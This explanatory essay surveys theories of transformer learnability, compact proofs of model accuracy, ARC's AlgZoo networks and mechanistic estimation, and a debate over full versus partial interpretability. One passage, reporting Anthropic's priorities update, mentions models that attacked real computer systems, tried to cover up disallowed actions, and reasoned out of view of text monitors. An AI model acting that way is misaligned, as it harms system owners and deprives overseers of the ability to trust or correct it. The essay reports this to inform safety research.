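Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of training them. They worked out whether each theory implies that a given task is easy or hard, proving new results where the answer was unknown. Then they trained transformers on 19 types of task, with inputs of up to 256 elements. In a second experiment, they trained on inputs of 8 to 32 elements and tested on inputs of up to 256, using three model sizes and nine positional encodings.

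Six of the theories describe what transformers can express. The bottom row gives the score for calling every task hard.

| Theory | Basis for its predictions | Correct on learning (of 19) | Correct on longer inputs (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Programs that count | 16 | 13 |
| Star-free | Attention to one earlier position at a time | 15 | 10 |
| AC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits without majority gates | 12 | 8 |
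| BAPO | Information that must pass from earlier to later positions | 12 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | Fixed-depth circuits with majority gates | 10 | 8 |
| MPC | Many machines exchanging messages | 10 | 8 |
| Every task is hard | None | 11 | 10 |

TC⁰ and MPC are slightly less accurate than labeling every task hard. Under both, 17 of the 19 tasks count as easy because neither theory rules them out, but training failed on most of the harder ones. The seventh theory, sensitivity, is the only one about learning. It applies to nine of the tasks in the first experiment and correctly predicts six.

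C-RASP predicts the results best, which gives the length-generalization conjecture decent support, but some of its predictions about longer inputs are wrong. It has programs for two kinds of brackets with limited nesting, but no network kept working on them up to 256 elements. It has no program for the induction task, because it can't look up a position by its content, yet networks with 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding learned that task and handled the longer inputs.

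A correct prediction can also rest on the wrong reason. C-RASP, AC⁰ and the star-free theory all predict that parity is hard because their models can't express it. But the networks failed even on 8-bit strings, where parity can be expressed. These networks also couldn't check whether a particular edge exists in a graph until Altabaa and colleagues trained them to answer for every edge instead of just one.

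The grading was generous, since a task counted as learnable if one of five seeds reached 90% (adjusted for guessing on most tasks). On balanced brackets with unlimited nesting, only one seed of one combination out of 27 succeeded on longer inputs. This shows that training can find a solution, but the learnability premise requires ordinary training to find it regularly.

Altabaa and colleagues also gave most of the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning turned off. The small transformers had learned to find the majority in a list and to look up an item by its position, but none of the language models could do either once the input reached 128 elements. The language models could check whether an edge exists, which the small transformers had failed to learn. The tasks that small networks learned in training therefore poorly predicted what a large language model could do in a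 single pass. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at 128 elements.

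## Proofs about one trained network

A researcher who already has a trained network doesn't need the learnability premise, because they can prove things about the weights that training produced. If small networks are easy to understand, they should also be the easiest networks to prove things about.

### A guaranteed accuracy for a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head, no feedforward part and about 8,300 weights. The transformers' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

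The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 when a number gets larger by one, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. On the input 20, 35, 8, 34, the head gives 35 about 77% of its weight and 34 nearly all the rest, and the network outputs 35. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, as in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

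Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but each extra number in the input list would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64. A compact proof uses a shorter calculation. A general argument shows that this calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type, so doing it with one network's weights gives a guaranteed minimum for that network's accuracy.

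The biggest saving needs only the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the largest number is m, the last number is q, and the other two are a and b. A wrong answer beats m only if a certain sum is positive. Leaving aside the small effect of position, the sum has one term for each number:

M + Q + f(a) + f(b)

This is the average of M + Q + 2f(a) and M + Q + 2f(b), the sums for the inputs with two a's and with two b's. If the network gets both of those inputs right, it must also get the input with one a and one b right. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it accounts for position by assuming the worst order.

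Shorter proofs also use the mechanism. The attention scores barely depend on the last number and rise steadily with a number's size, so a proof can group all numbers well below the maximum and use the worst case for the whole group.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
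| Also use the attention mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but find the worst case of each error separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they add up errors. Two errors may depend on the same number but reach their worst cases at different values of it, so adding those worst cases overstates the total. The better version first takes the part of one error that depends only on the shared number and moves it into the other error.

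The proof in the second row is four million times shorter than running the network on every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Using the mechanism makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the bound by 25 more points, which is a poor trade at this size. The trade would be better with a larger range of numbers, because the length of the proof that uses the mechanism grows with the square of the range instead of its cube.

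### Why the guarantee gets weaker

A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves unexplained. The 64-by-64 table of attention scores almost perfectly follows a single pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next one. But the table is the product of several weight matrices, and when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the accuracy guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, this is a serious problem for deeper networks, where errors can combine across more layers.

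The guarantee can also be used to test an explanation. Among proofs of the same length, networks that fitted the simple attention pattern more closely tended to get better guarantees, although the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation even in the clearest case. Compact proofs also provided the guarantees for the group-operation networks. For larger models, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behavior.

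### Estimates instead of guarantees

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained to do simple tasks. ARC studies the theory of AI alignment and funded the work on compact proofs. The largest network its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They could not fully explain one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort.

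ARC treats an explanation of a network as a *mechanistic estimate* of its accuracy, meaning one deduced from the network's structure instead of from its answers to sample inputs. A very crude example is guessing 10% accuracy for a network that chooses among ten answers. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) had earlier worked on such an estimate for a network that finds the largest of k numbers.

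A good estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. This is hard because running the 432-parameter network on 1,000 random lists takes only about 2.9 million multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points.

ARC's stricter standard is *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. Checking that a weight is positive adds one bit, because it had an even chance of being negative. Finding that two values agree to within one part in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits. Any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy after all the checks adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights.

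### The second-largest of two numbers

The 10-parameter network is recurrent, with two hidden ReLU units and no biases. It reads two numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is simply the smaller one. ARC worked out how the trained network does this and used the result to write an exact version by hand:

after the first number: a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(−x₁)
after the second: p = ReLU(x₂ − a + b), q = ReLU(−x₂ + a − b)
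scores: p − q for the first position, q − p for the second

Since a − b is always x₁, the score for the first position is x₂ − x₁, which is positive exactly when the first number is smaller. For 3 and 5, a is 3 and b is 0, so p is 2 and q is 0. The scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

All the weights in this version are 1 or −1. The trained network's weights have the same signs, but their magnitudes are not all 1. After rescaling the hidden units in a way that doesn't change the network's output, its input weights are also 1 and −1. Each unit's weight on its own previous value is between −1 and 0, and its weight on the other unit's previous value is at least 1.

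If the two numbers are far enough apart, only one of p and q is active, and these limits guarantee the right answer. If they are close together, both units are active and the network in effect compares c₁x₁ with c₂x₂, where c₁ and c₂ differ by about one part in 2,048. If c₁ is larger than c₂ by that much, the network puts x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.0003 in the wrong order.

This is enough to calculate the error rate. We can plot each pair of numbers as a point on a plane. The test inputs come from a standard bell curve, so all directions from the origin are equally likely. The network is wrong only in two thin wedges, one on each side of the origin, between the line x₁ = x₂ and the line where its own answer changes. The slopes of the two lines differ by 1/2,048, which makes each wedge about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. Together the wedges cover

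(1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

of the circle, very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to get this close.

ARC's surprise total is about 40 bits. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14, the two near-equalities for 22, and four comparisons between coefficients for 4. Those four comparisons seem to follow from the sizes already checked, so 36 may be a fairer total. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization done in training, but it didn't measure that amount, so the threshold for full understanding is fairly loose.

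### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four hidden units and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. For the smaller network, ARC had checked every combination of active and inactive units. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in deeper networks the checks would eventually require more bits than the weights contain. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, though they are less sure they fully understand this network. They also used the analysis to build a 99.99% accurate version by hand.

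The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Here the researchers looked for units with recognizable roles. Units 2 and 4 work together, and with x for the latest number, they approximately compute

new u₂ = ReLU(u₂ + u₄)
new u₄ = ReLU(x − u₂ − u₄)

| Number read | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₂ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| u₄ | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. Unit 7 holds the difference between the largest number so far and the latest. Units 6 and 1 hold the same difference with the second-latest or third-latest number left out.

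Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the maximum drops to the second-largest. ARC extended this idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. The hand-built network is more accurate than the trained one but also larger, with 726 parameters. It doesn't explain the trained network, because ARC couldn't match most of the trained units to hand-built ones. Most of the other 11 trained units have dense connections, and the formulas for the five units are only approximate. ARC did not work out how those errors affect the accuracy.

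### Attempts on the 432-parameter network

ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate for this network that matches sampling. The first forum reply to *AlgZoo* described units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those units' values overall and about 95% on some subsets. The reply explained only partly how the weights produce this behaviour and did not examine ten of the other units.

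In a longer series of replies, Keane described the whole hidden state as moving along a spiral. The output weights turn the angle on the spiral into a position in the list. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, helps distinguish whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

Keane found that the network was 100% accurate when he set every input except the two largest numbers to zero. Removing the other eight numbers made the spiral much easier to see, but the result also suggests that they cause the network's errors. An account of the simplified inputs therefore can't explain why the accuracy is 95.3%. When someone asked whether he could turn his account into an accuracy estimate, he worked out which units are active at each step. That reduces the network to a linear calculation, but a different one for each pair of positions. Neither Keane nor the first person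 to reply estimated the accuracy.

Keane also reported that removing almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy. A small network has little room for redundant parts, but its units may have to work together in complicated ways. This weakens the expectation that a tight size limit gives a network an orderly internal structure.

### A larger network that is easier to estimate

ARC's researchers have had more success with some much larger networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied feedforward networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each and about 330,000 weights, all random. They tried to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it on any inputs.

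Each unit's weighted sum in a wide random network has hundreds of small terms, so it nearly follows a bell curve. If the curve has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average output of a ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The method calculates such averages layer by layer. For greater accuracy, it also tracks how units vary together and how far their values depart from a bell curve. It outperformed sampling across amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

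Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error depends on depth divided by width, so extra width would make a network easier to estimate. The 432-parameter network is at a disadvantage because it has only 16 hidden units and because training has adjusted their weights to work together. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random networks to part of the base case of a proof by induction and trained networks to the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder.

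In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, again for random networks. The second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep and closed on October 17, 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

### Full understanding or partial understanding

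OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes mechanistic interpretability as aiming to completely reverse engineer a model's computations. Several leading teams no longer make this their main aim. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe.

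AlgZoo was partly a response to this debate. ARC argues that the ambitious side of the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. ARC thinks that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand models with billions. Because language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, ARC regards fully understanding the AlgZoo networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

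That doesn't quite follow, because a language model may do the same task in a way that is easier to understand. It can attend to every number in a list, so it doesn't have to compress the list into 16 running values. AlgZoo is better evidence about methods for explaining networks. If a method can't explain a trained network with 432 parameters, it is hard to see how it could fully explain one with billions, unless it relies on the network being wide.

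Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly to understand models fully. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained in December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but many of Lindsey's reasons for the change concern urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. The team also increasingly has to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

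Partial understanding may well be enough for these purposes. An investigator who wants to know why a model did something on one occasion doesn't need to calculate its accuracy over all possible inputs. ARC is more interested in failures that nobody has seen yet. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the failure, but a good mechanistic estimate could reveal the risk. On random networks, the advantage of ARC's methods over sampling grew as the events became rarer.

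Researchers at the company Goodfire are more optimistic about large networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most hidden units in models with up to trillions of parameters. An early image model had seemed unreadable because almost none of the units in its last layer had a clear role. Cammarata attributes this mainly to the model's architecture and to weak tools, and reports that 99–100% of last-layer units are easy to interpret in a model with a better architecture but the same size and training data. In a companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that units have concise descriptions that help predict when they will be active.

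If these results hold up, a large network may be easier to read unit by unit than a tiny one. The results still wouldn't meet ARC's standard, because describing the units isn't enough to calculate how often the network is right. ARC wants an algorithm to produce such estimates, and doesn't expect people to calculate them by reading networks. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".
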